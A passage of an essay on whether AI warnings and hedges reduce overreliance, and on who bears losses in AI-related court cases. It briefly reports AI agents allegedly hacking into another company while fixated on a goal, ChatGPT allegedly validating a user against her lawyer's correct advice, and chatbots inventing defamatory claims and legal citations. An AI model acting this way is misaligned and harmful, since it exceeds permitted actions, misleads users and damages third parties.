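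The survey also asked people to mark phrases they liked or disliked in sample explanations of AI. Likes outnumbered dislikes by 3.9 to 1 for advice to check and verify information, but by only 1.4 to 1 for a statement that AI can make mistakes. Kelley and colleagues recommend specific advice on checking and fewer repeated, vague warnings. The recommendation is sensible, but these ratings don't show whether people would follow the advice. Three of the five authors also work at Google, which sells AI products.

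### Do general warnings change decisions?

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. In each of three written cases, the students chose between two diagnoses, then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other one was correct. A randomly chosen group also saw the notice displayed prominently. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the notice and 15.9% of the time with it.

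The paper's title is stronger than this result supports. The confidence interval is so wide that the notice could have more than halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier experiments of this kind, so a warning had little trust to reduce. Because the researchers had made every case ambiguous, switching was not clearly a mistake. The trial suggests that the notice adds little for people who already distrust ChatGPT, but it doesn't show how the notice affects people who trust it.

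Reminders inside the answer have done slightly better. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 online workers two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might lack context. This group told good advice from bad better than people who saw no reminder, but only on the logic questions. The researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so the one positive result may be due to chance.

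*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports similar evidence from a classroom experiment with 199 computer science students. The students used a tutor built on GPT-4, which turned out to explain one difficult question badly. Their average mark on that question fell by 0.10 out of 1 after they used the tutor, while their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers concluded that reminders to double-check, placed in the tutor's answers, may have reduced reliance on its bad advice.

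Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether people stop noticing warnings. Participants in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* saw advice only four times, whereas a regular ChatGPT user sees the same notice every day. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found signs that people ignore warnings in familiar positions. People who saw a banner at the top of AI-generated information rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.11 on average, while those who saw no disclaimer averaged 3.12. This measure is weak because it is unclear what the second group was rating, but it provides no evidence that the banner worked. Some participants took AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty, and one reported more confidence in the information as a result. OpenAI had worried about this reaction to hedging, but a few comments don't show how common it is.

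A warning that makes people more skeptical of AI may still not protect them from its false claims. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which a warning about AI as a source reduced people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims written by AI.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

Unlike a notice, a hedge can apply to one answer and not the next. In September 2023, Kim and colleagues ran the most useful test of hedging. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. Participants could use any source, and most also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine and adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong.

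One group saw the answers without hedges. For another, half the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". A third group saw impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The table shows how often participants' final answers were correct. (The figures are estimates from separate statistical models, so the last two columns don't average exactly to the first.)

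| Group | All questions | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy by about nine points, almost entirely because people accepted fewer wrong answers. The smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. But people who saw first-person hedges still accepted just over half of the wrong answers, and they did no better overall than people who had no AI.

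These results give little support to OpenAI's suggestion that hedging may increase overreliance. Participants did not rate the hedging systems as significantly more trustworthy, and first-person hedges made them less willing to use the system. Hedging some answers could still make the others seem certain, which should lead people to accept more of the unhedged wrong answers than the group that never saw a hedge. On those questions, the first-person group was right 43.6% of the time and the impersonal group 32.8%, compared with 33.0% for the group without hedges. There was no sign of that effect either, at least in a session of about 20 minutes. OpenAI was also concerned that users might grow less attentive to hedges over time, which a single session can't test.

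The strength of the wording matters too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would use a model's answer to a trivia question instead of looking it up. They relied on it 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

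### When a hedge helps people choose what to check

People respond to hedges, but a hedge can guide them to errors only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. The table compares a model that hedges half its answers at random with one that hedges mostly when it is wrong. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Random: hedged | Random: not hedged | Informative: hedged | Informative: not hedged |
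|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 40 | 40 | 8 | 72 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 10 | 16 | 4 |

With random hedges, one in five answers is wrong whether hedged or not, so a user who checks all 50 hedged answers finds ten errors. With informative hedges, the user checks only 24 answers and finds 16 errors, leaving four among the 76 unchecked answers.

More generally, let *e* be the share of all answers that are wrong, *w* the share of wrong answers that the model hedges, and *r* the share of right answers that it hedges. The chance that a hedged answer is wrong is then

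*e* × *w* / (*e* × *w* + (1 − *e*) × *r*).

An answer with a warning is more likely to be wrong than the average answer only if the model adds warnings more often to wrong answers than to right ones. A model that adds the same caution to every medical or legal answer warns equally often on both. OpenAI's training rubric for GPT-4, which rewarded disclaimers on medical and legal advice, pushed the model toward doing this.

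Kim and colleagues also placed their hedges at random, yet the first-person ones improved accuracy. This was possible because their AI was wrong half the time and people did better without it, so almost anything that made them more doubtful would have helped. With a better model, random hedges could do harm by leading people to reject correct answers. Within the impersonal group, accuracy was 15.2 points higher on hedged than on unhedged answers when the AI was wrong, but 11.7 points lower when it was right. At those rates, random hedging improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 43% of the time:

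11.7 / (11.7 + 15.2) = 0.43.

For first-person hedges, the threshold is closer to 30%. These thresholds are rough, because comparing whole groups shows no loss on correct answers. Still, if a model is right nine times in ten, hedges are probably worth having only if they are well placed.

### Could models hedge in the right places?

Models' internal probabilities contain some of the information needed to hedge well. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers then calculated how often a correct answer received a higher estimate than an incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. Participants' estimates ranked the correct answer higher 59% to 60% of the time,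 compared with 75% to 78% for the models' internal probabilities.

The usual explanations therefore left out much of the information that readers could have got from the models' own probabilities. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People's estimates were noticeably more accurate when the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability. The researchers selected these cases afterwards, so nobody used a system that consistently matched its wording to its probability.

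Participants got better at judging when to doubt the model, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most lacked the knowledge to correct it, and a hedge is useful only to someone who has a way to find the right answer. In the experiments where participants gave their own answers, they were right 33% of the time when they overruled the model, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

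### The decline of medical disclaimers

While researchers were testing better hedges, developers' models were dropping a familiar one, the medical disclaimer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025 and counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

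| Model's release year | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

GPT-4 gave a disclaimer in 16.5% of its answers, while GPT-4.5, released in 2025, gave none. The yearly averages depend on which models the researchers included. In 2024, for example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, far above that year's average.

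Sharma and colleagues also report a fall in disclaimers for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to about 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images, which would put the average for that year's four models at about 10%. The trend is clearly downward, but the fall for images was probably smaller than reported.

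The researchers recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer. Because it would appear on right and wrong answers alike, it would not help patients decide which ones to check. The disclaimers that disappeared were not well targeted either. GPT-3.5 Turbo added them to 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can be dangerous.

The study shows that a safeguard OpenAI relied on in 2023 can fade without any public decision to remove it. Across the image tests, more accurate models also tended to include fewer disclaimers. If that pattern holds more widely, users of better models will see fewer reminders that the models still make errors. The study does not show that models now express less doubt about particular claims. It did not count advice to consult a doctor, and because the researchers used the API, they did not measure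 the notices in consumer apps.

### Making people do some of the work

A notice takes users almost no effort, partly because they can ignore it. Designers can instead require some effort before a person accepts an answer. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment on nutrition decisions, in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance. One common version makes people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's.

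Everyone in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* had to answer before seeing the model's advice, so the experiment can't show how much answering first helps. It does show that answering first doesn't always prevent overreliance. When people's bean estimates differed clearly from the model's, they moved at least slightly towards its advice about 80% of the time, although much of that advice was poor.

The same experiment tested two other designs. In one, the model argued for an answer without stating it, so participants had to work out what it was recommending. They got better at rejecting bad advice on both tasks, but took significantly longer and, by one measure, also ignored more good advice about the beans. The other design highlighted words the model had assigned a low probability. This helped people reject bad advice on the logic questions, but they viewed the advice less favorably. Neither design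 clearly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

On the logic questions, participants were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% after seeing the advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the advice had it. Measures that make people more skeptical of all advice can't close much of that gap, because people then reject good advice along with bad.

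Showing sources is more promising than just asking people to check, because it makes checking easier. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in a controlled experiment with 308 people. According to Blanchard and colleagues, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while source links reduced reliance on wrong ones. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared aids for people checking AI answers against a document. Those who got an AI-written explanation trusted the AI more and missed more of its errors than those who had only the document. Those who got short extracts from the document tended to make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers, perhaps because the extracts left out something they needed.

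Sources protect only people who read them, and participants in the medical-question experiment often didn't open the links. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes the dilemma: an interface that demands constant checking burdens users, while one that only shows that an answer has sources may falsely reassure them. A respondent to Kelley and colleagues' survey complained about the burden, saying that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI."

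More specific warnings could reduce that burden. In a 2023 study that Blanchard and colleagues describe, people caught more errors across three kinds of task when they had a description of where the AI tended to fail. The deployer of a tax chatbot could, for example, advise users to check its answers for missing exceptions and income limits, the kind of error LITRG found in GOV.UK Chat. Such advice takes more work than a general notice, because the deployer has to test the system first and update the advice when the model changes.

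A mandatory check before submission is the strictest option, and none of the studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review tested one for legal filings. Rule 11 is already a version of this requirement in the courts, but Peter LoDuca still signed the brief in *Mata* without reading the cases. Such a requirement works only if someone can see whether the check took place. For invented cases, an automatic citation lookup at filing would meet that condition and take lawyers little time.

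### What the court cases say about warnings

*Mata* was a far more vivid warning to lawyers than any disclaimer under a chat box, yet Charlotin's database has since grown to more than 2,300 cases. Blanchard and colleagues infer that awareness, policies and general warnings may not be enough when checking is optional, burdensome or easy to skip. That is a fair conclusion about the people in the database, but we can't tell from it how many others read about *Mata*, checked their citations and removed the fakes.

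The number of failures can grow even if warnings work well. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 lawyers draft briefs with AI in one year, and 50 of them cite invented cases. Three years later, 20,000 lawyers use AI and 400 cite invented cases. The number of failures has risen eightfold, but the share of users who fail has fallen from 5% to 2%. Better models could also explain that fall, so even if we knew the failure rate, we could not tell how much the warnings contributed.

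Individual cases are better evidence of why warnings fail. Steven Schwartz relied on ChatGPT despite the notice on its homepage, and the Alabama lawyer cited more nonexistent cases after being caught. Others, such as LoDuca, signed work that someone else had prepared with AI. A chatbot's notice reaches the person typing the question, who is often not the person signing the document.

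## Who bears the loss when the user had been warned?

A notice under a chat box may do little to make people check an answer, but it can matter in court. A company can argue that it warned users the answer might be false, so anyone who relied on the answer should bear the loss. The person who lost money can reply that the notice proves the company foresaw the harm. Both arguments are harder to apply when the person who suffered the loss is not the person who saw the notice, which is often the case.

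### Lawyers and others who file in court

Lawyers had a duty to check citations before language models existed, since Rule 11, which the judge applied in *Mata*, required a reasonable inquiry. In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest professional body for US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on how existing ethics rules apply to AI. According to *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026), the ABA tells lawyers to understand the benefits and risks of AI systems, protect clients' confidential information, and carefully review any output before relying on it.

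The opinion is advisory, but it weakens ignorance as an excuse. In 2023, Steven Schwartz told the court he had been unaware that ChatGPT's content could be false. A lawyer who said that today would be admitting a failure to understand the tool. In June 2026, a law librarian at UNC Law Library wrote of such cases that "we know the risks, and these are them." Lawyers had the same duty before the warnings, but they can no longer excuse neglecting it by saying they didn't know the risks.

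Several courts wrote the duty into their own rules in 2026. Under the Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), anyone who signs a court document represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Judges can impose sanctions if a filing does not meet this standard. The penalties can include a reprimand, dismissal of the case and payment of lawyers' fees, according to ABA Journal. The rule took effect on June 15, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026).

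If a cited case doesn't exist, the signer's statement is false even if the signer believed the case was real. In *Mata*, the judge could impose sanctions only after finding bad faith. The Florida wording doesn't mention bad faith, though a judge could still treat an honest mistake more leniently.

Some local courts in Florida had required people to disclose their use of AI, but the Florida Supreme Court (2026) preferred a single statewide approach. A rule about accuracy also has an advantage over one about disclosure, because it covers people who don't know that AI was involved. The English prosecutor whose nonexistent precedent apparently came from a search engine's AI answer might have seen nothing to disclose.

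Texas revised its Rule 13 with similar aims. The official comment, published by Texas Courts, mentions "fabricated authorities, quotations, and holdings", so it clearly covers real cases that a filing misdescribes. Florida's phrase "accurately cited" is less clear about such cases. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule* (2026) also gives hallucination as a reason for regulating AI use in filings.

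The Florida and Texas rules also apply to people who represent themselves, unlike Formal Opinion 512, which interprets ethics rules for lawyers. Previously, only lawyers had to certify anything about a filing under Florida's rule, according to LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations with New Rule* (2026). People without lawyers now sign the same statement but have fewer ways to check it. They can use a free database to find out whether a case exists, but it is much harder for them to judge whether the case supports their argument.

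Courts have differed over how strictly to treat people who represent themselves. Pierga describes a January 2026 case in which the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, declined to punish a self-represented man suspected of citing invented cases, but wrote that such litigants must "shoulder responsibility" for accuracy. Other courts have fined people $2,900 and $10,000.

These penalties may not compensate the people who lost money. The $5,000 in *Mata* went to the court, although Avianca's lawyers had spent time searching for decisions that did not exist. Florida's rule allows an order to pay the other side's legal fees, which would move the cost of such a search to the person who signed the document.

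### Companies that put a chatbot in front of customers

A developer's warning also weakens a deployer's excuses. The GPT-4 system card warned about hallucination, so a business that later built a support chatbot on the model could hardly claim that a false answer was unforeseeable.

Repeating the warning to customers gives the business only limited protection. The tribunal in *Moffatt* did not decide whether a prominent disclaimer would have helped Air Canada, but "This chatbot can make mistakes" doesn't show a customer where to find the right answer. A notice identifying the page with the binding refund policy would be more useful, and would give the company a better argument that relying on the chatbot alone was unreasonable.

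### Walters v. OpenAI

Developers have had more success with warnings. Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI for defamation over a conversation he took no part in. According to Thyagarajan, in *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, it took place on May 3, 2023, seven weeks after GPT-4's release. (ChatGPT offered both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by then, so the date does not establish which model was involved.)

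The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link. After further requests, it produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money, an accusation ChatGPT had invented. ABA Journal reports that Riehl worked out that it was false within about an hour and a half and never published it.

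On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of a trial court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on*, sets out three independent grounds:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating facts about Walters.
2. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault.
3. Walters could not recover any damages.

The first ground depended heavily on what Riehl knew. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff". Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT could make things up. He was also using a version of ChatGPT whose information ended before the lawsuit was filed.

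On the second ground, Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released a product it knew would hallucinate. Cason rejected this, and the law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes her reasoning that such a rule would make a developer liable for every mistake, however much care it took. Walters also offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. OpenAI's expert described the company's efforts to reduce errors and warn users as industry-leading, and Walters did not challenge that evidence.

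So admitting that the model makes mistakes did not prove negligence, and the effort to publicize those mistakes counted as evidence of care. AEI, an American think tank, argues that the outcome encourages developers to disclose their products' flaws. That is a benefit, since a rule that treated every warning as an admission of negligence would encourage companies to publish less.

The disclaimers helped OpenAI twice, but the company would have won without them. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages, and he had not requested a retraction, which he had to do before seeking punitive damages. Goldman therefore thinks the case offers only limited guidance. He also points out that OpenAI, as the leading company, largely sets the industry standard by which a court would judge its care.

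Riehl's skepticism is a poor guide to how other readers respond. The medical-question experiment by Kim and colleagues showed that people often accept a wrong answer even when the AI expresses doubt about it. A court that assumed every warned reader disbelieves a chatbot would contradict this evidence. Tedone also expects the disclaimer argument to become harder to sustain as people trust AI more.

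### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

In May 2026, a German court gave much less weight to what users supposedly know. The case concerned AI Overviews, summaries that Google generates in response to a search. When someone typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop, Verlagshaus24, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January, two searches for that combination produced Overviews that began with "yes" and associated the publisher with subscription traps and unconnected companies. The first source Google listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

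The publisher and a related company complained to Google by email on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A similar Overview appeared on February 10. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information.

On May 28, a regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims. Each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000. The court also ordered Google to pay 80% of the court costs. It awarded no damages because this was an interim injunction.

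German law had long held search engines that merely list other people's pages liable only if they failed to act after someone notified them of an obvious violation. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that this protection does not cover a company's own statements. The Munich judges treated the Overviews as Google's own statements, mainly because the Overviews contained claims found in none of the linked sources. They added that Google could compare its summary with those sources, whereas it has no practical way to investigate every page it lists. People can also use the internet without AI summaries, so the usual reason for protecting search engines did not apply.

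Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges gave three answers:

1. The chance to disprove a statement by further research does not normally free the speaker from liability. German courts apply the same principle to newspaper headlines that readers can understand without opening the paper.
2. The Overview was a complete answer with no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it.
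3. The feature would be much less useful if everyone treated it as unreliable and had to check every link.

Only the second answer depends on the absence of a warning. A clear notice on each Overview would have strengthened Google's case on that point, but the other two answers would still stand. The third is especially difficult for AI companies, because they sell their products as a way to save the time that checking would take.

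The court also considered who else the publishers could sue. The owners of the linked pages had not made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, victims of less obvious falsehoods would have no adequate remedy.

Connor (2026) reported on June 12, in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, that the ruling was not yet final and that Google said it would appeal. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the company said that Overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, but the court's main finding was that the two Overviews in this case had failed to do so.

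Other German courts have not all taken the same approach. Vetrugno sees the courts converging towards liability, citing decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle and dismissed the case because the disputed summary was not false. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search summaries. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that the Berlin judges thought users understood that the summaries were drawn from other websites. The Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which could settle some of the disagreement.

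### Why the Georgia and Munich courts reached different results

Different attitudes to disclaimers explain only part of the contrast. The two courts considered different facts and asked different legal questions.

| | Walters v. OpenAI | Munich ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | One journalist, who disbelieved the claim | Anyone who made the search |
| Warning | Repeated, and the reader had seen it | None in the Overview's text |
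| Fault required | At least negligence | None |
| Main remedy sought | Money | An order to stop |
| Complaint before the lawsuit | No retraction request | Email and online form |

In Germany, a person can get a court order to stop a false and damaging statement without proving that the speaker was careless. This rule is easier to justify for such orders than for damages, because a careful company can usually comply without paying for past harm. The Munich ruling does not establish that Google would have to compensate the publishers for lost sales. Tedone suggests that Walters's claim might also have failed in England, because he would have had to show serious harm to his reputation.

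The judges also disagreed about how liability would affect the industry. Cason feared that Walters's rule would prevent a developer from running a model like ChatGPT at all. The Munich court noted that Google had made a similar claim about AI in search engines without substantiating it. Both positions are reasonable because the courts were considering different rules. Paying damages for every mistake could ruin a developer, but comparing a disputed summary with its sources after a complaint is manageable. The Munich judges did not decide whether Google's duty to check begins only when someone complains, because the publishers had complained.

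### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

A more expensive dispute concerns Nippon Life, an insurer that never used ChatGPT and about which ChatGPT produced no damaging falsehoods. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the company in January 2024 and agreed not to bring it again. About a year later, she asked her lawyer to reopen the case, and he told her she couldn't.

Nippon's complaint, filed in federal court in Chicago in March 2026, alleges that she then uploaded the lawyer's letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her. ChatGPT allegedly said yes. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. In February 2025, the judge refused, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit."

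Dela Torre kept litigating, and Nippon's complaint attributes 21 motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements in the first case to ChatGPT's help, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. In *ChatGPT on trial*, Curtis-Ives (2026) reports another 44 motions and other requests in a second lawsuit, along with 14 requests for the judge to take notice of particular facts. Nippon says that one citation, to *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, is fabricated. Nippon is seeking $300,000 for the cost of responding, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from giving legal assistance in Illinois.

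The insurer makes three claims against OpenAI:

- It induced Dela Torre to break the settlement.
- It helped her abuse the court process.
- It practiced law without a license.

The third claim has received the most attention, but it may not suit Nippon's situation. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, notes that a friend without a license who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. But Illinois has separate statutes for unlicensed individuals and for corporations, and Nippon relied on the first. Kalish also cites an 1841 Illinois decision that explained the restriction as a way to protect litigants from unskilled representatives. In this case, the litigant who needed that protection was Nippon's opponent, Dela Torre.

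The abuse-of-process claim fits the insurer's loss more closely. National Law Review points out that the court could decide it without ruling on whether a chatbot can practice law. Nippon would have to persuade the court that OpenAI's system foreseeably produced meritless filings that harmed someone other than the user.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit in May 2026. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes the company's argument that ChatGPT is not a person and does not have "any degree of legal knowledge or skill". OpenAI argued that ChatGPT helps people with research and so "advances access to justice in courts". It added that, under the terms they accept, users must not treat its answers as a replacement for professional advice. The company argued that Dela Torre was entitled to use ChatGPT and responsible for what she filed, and that the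 judge in her own case could deal with any bad arguments.

Kalish accuses OpenAI of wanting to have it both ways by promoting ChatGPT as useful for legal work while describing it as a program that merely predicts words. The two descriptions don't strictly contradict each other, since a tool can be useful without understanding anything. The condition about professional advice is harder to reconcile with the claim about access to justice, because people who represent themselves usually have no professional to consult, which is often why they turned to ChatGPT.

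Nippon replied that a manufacturer is responsible for its tools and that OpenAI's training choices supply any intent the law requires. It also cited OpenAI's account of AI agents hacking into another company, in which OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. OpenAI contends that persistence is not the same as desiring an outcome. The case was still pending when Kalish wrote about it on October 9, 2026, so all of these remain allegations.

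### OpenAI's October 2025 policy

The lawsuit also disputes the meaning of a change OpenAI made to its terms on October 29, 2025. The revised terms restrict giving tailored advice in fields that require a license, "such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional," as quoted in AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*. Nippon treats the change as evidence that OpenAI knew people were using ChatGPT for legal services and acted only after the harm had occurred.

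Curtis-Ives writes that no such restriction existed before that date. But in the GPT-4 system card of March 2023, OpenAI had already said its usage policies prohibited offering legal or health advice with its models. This weakens the argument that the 2025 wording was a sudden admission, but strengthens the argument that OpenAI foresaw the risk, because the company had identified this use as a problem almost two years before Dela Torre uploaded her lawyer's letter.

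A policy like this can shift blame without changing what the product does. A person without a lawyer who has ChatGPT draft a motion may have broken the policy, but they still have the motion. Eran Kahana, a lawyer quoted by Pierga, argues that the important issue is what a system is built to refuse, and that OpenAI "built a system with no such refusal architecture." Refusal would have prevented ChatGPT from helping Dela Torre reopen a settled case, but it would also prevent it from helping a tenant answer an eviction notice on time.

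### The argument for the cheapest checker

One way to assign a loss is to ask who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Legal scholars call this party the cheapest cost avoider. If the law makes that party pay for the loss, they have a reason to prevent it, and nobody spends more on prevention than necessary.

This seems to favor making users responsible, because they know what they want the answer for and how much is at stake. But a developer or deployer can sometimes build one check that serves everyone. Let *F* be the cost of building it, *c* the cost of running it once, *N* the number of answers and *u* the cost of a check by the user. The shared check is cheaper when

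*F* / *N* + *c* < *u*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a citation checker costs $2 million to build and five cents per answer to run, and that the product gives ten million legal answers. Checking each answer then costs 25 cents. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour and spends two minutes on a lookup uses $10 of time. The developer's check is far cheaper if it catches the same errors.

Tests by Liu and colleagues showed that software is better at catching invented cases than real cases that don't support the point they're cited for, so a lawyer still has to read the decision. If the loss should fall on whoever is best placed to catch the error, then who bears it depends on the error. Developers are well placed to catch invented cases, deployers know their own refund rules, and only the user may know that they signed a release two years ago.

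A general notice such as "AI can make mistakes" doesn't make any of these checks easier, so a customer who had no practical way to verify an answer before reading the notice still has none.

### The argument against shifting a foreseen harm

The opposing argument is that a company expecting users to ignore its warning can't fairly rely on that warning to pass the loss to them. OpenAI predicted overreliance in 2023, earns money from the product and decides how it behaves.

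The argument is strongest when the harm is serious and the developer could have taken a practical precaution. A medical case may soon test it. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a man's allegation that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery. A user in his position may well have seen a warning, but the injury is far more serious than a fine, and patients usually can't check medical advice the way lawyers can check a citation.

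Foresight alone is too broad a basis for liability, though. Carmakers know that some drivers will crash, but nobody expects them to pay for every accident. Cason similarly refused to find negligence just because a developer knew errors would happen. It would be more defensible to base liability on whether the developer took reasonable precautions against the harm it foresaw. A published warning would then count as one precaution among several, and its weight would depend on whether it worked.

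### A lawyer, a customer and an opponent in court

Under both arguments, the lawyer who files a false citation bears most of the responsibility. The lawyer is paid to read the authorities cited, signs the document, and had a duty to check it before any developer issued a warning. That the developer foresaw such errors adds little to its responsibility, because it could reasonably expect a lawyer to check. The case against the developer is stronger when it sells lawyers a research product by promoting its accuracy but omits an inexpensive citation lookup.

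When a customer asks a company's AI system about the company's own rules, there are two reasons for the company to bear the loss if the answer is wrong. It can check the answer once for everyone, and it can foresee that people will act on it. A general disclaimer should count for little unless it directs the customer to a better source that is easy to use.

A loss to the opponent in court is the hardest to assign. Nippon never saw ChatGPT's notice or agreed to its terms, so nobody can fairly say it accepted the risk. The terms could still affect the result if they show that Dela Torre, not OpenAI, was responsible for the filings. She also had far more specific warnings than any notice could give, because her lawyer and then a judge had told her that the case was closed, and she could have avoided the cost by ending her filings.

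Nippon may still be unable to recover $300,000 from Dela Torre, which is a practical reason to sue a wealthy developer but not by itself a good reason to hold the developer liable. The Munich court's concern about victims with nobody else to sue also applies less here, because Nippon can ask the judge in Dela Torre's case to restrict her filings or order her to pay costs.

The best argument against OpenAI is that ChatGPT may have told Dela Torre that her lawyer's correct advice was gaslighting, which would have encouraged her to distrust the person best placed to stop her. A citation checker might have removed *Carr v. Gateway* from her filings, but Nippon would still have had to answer dozens of motions.
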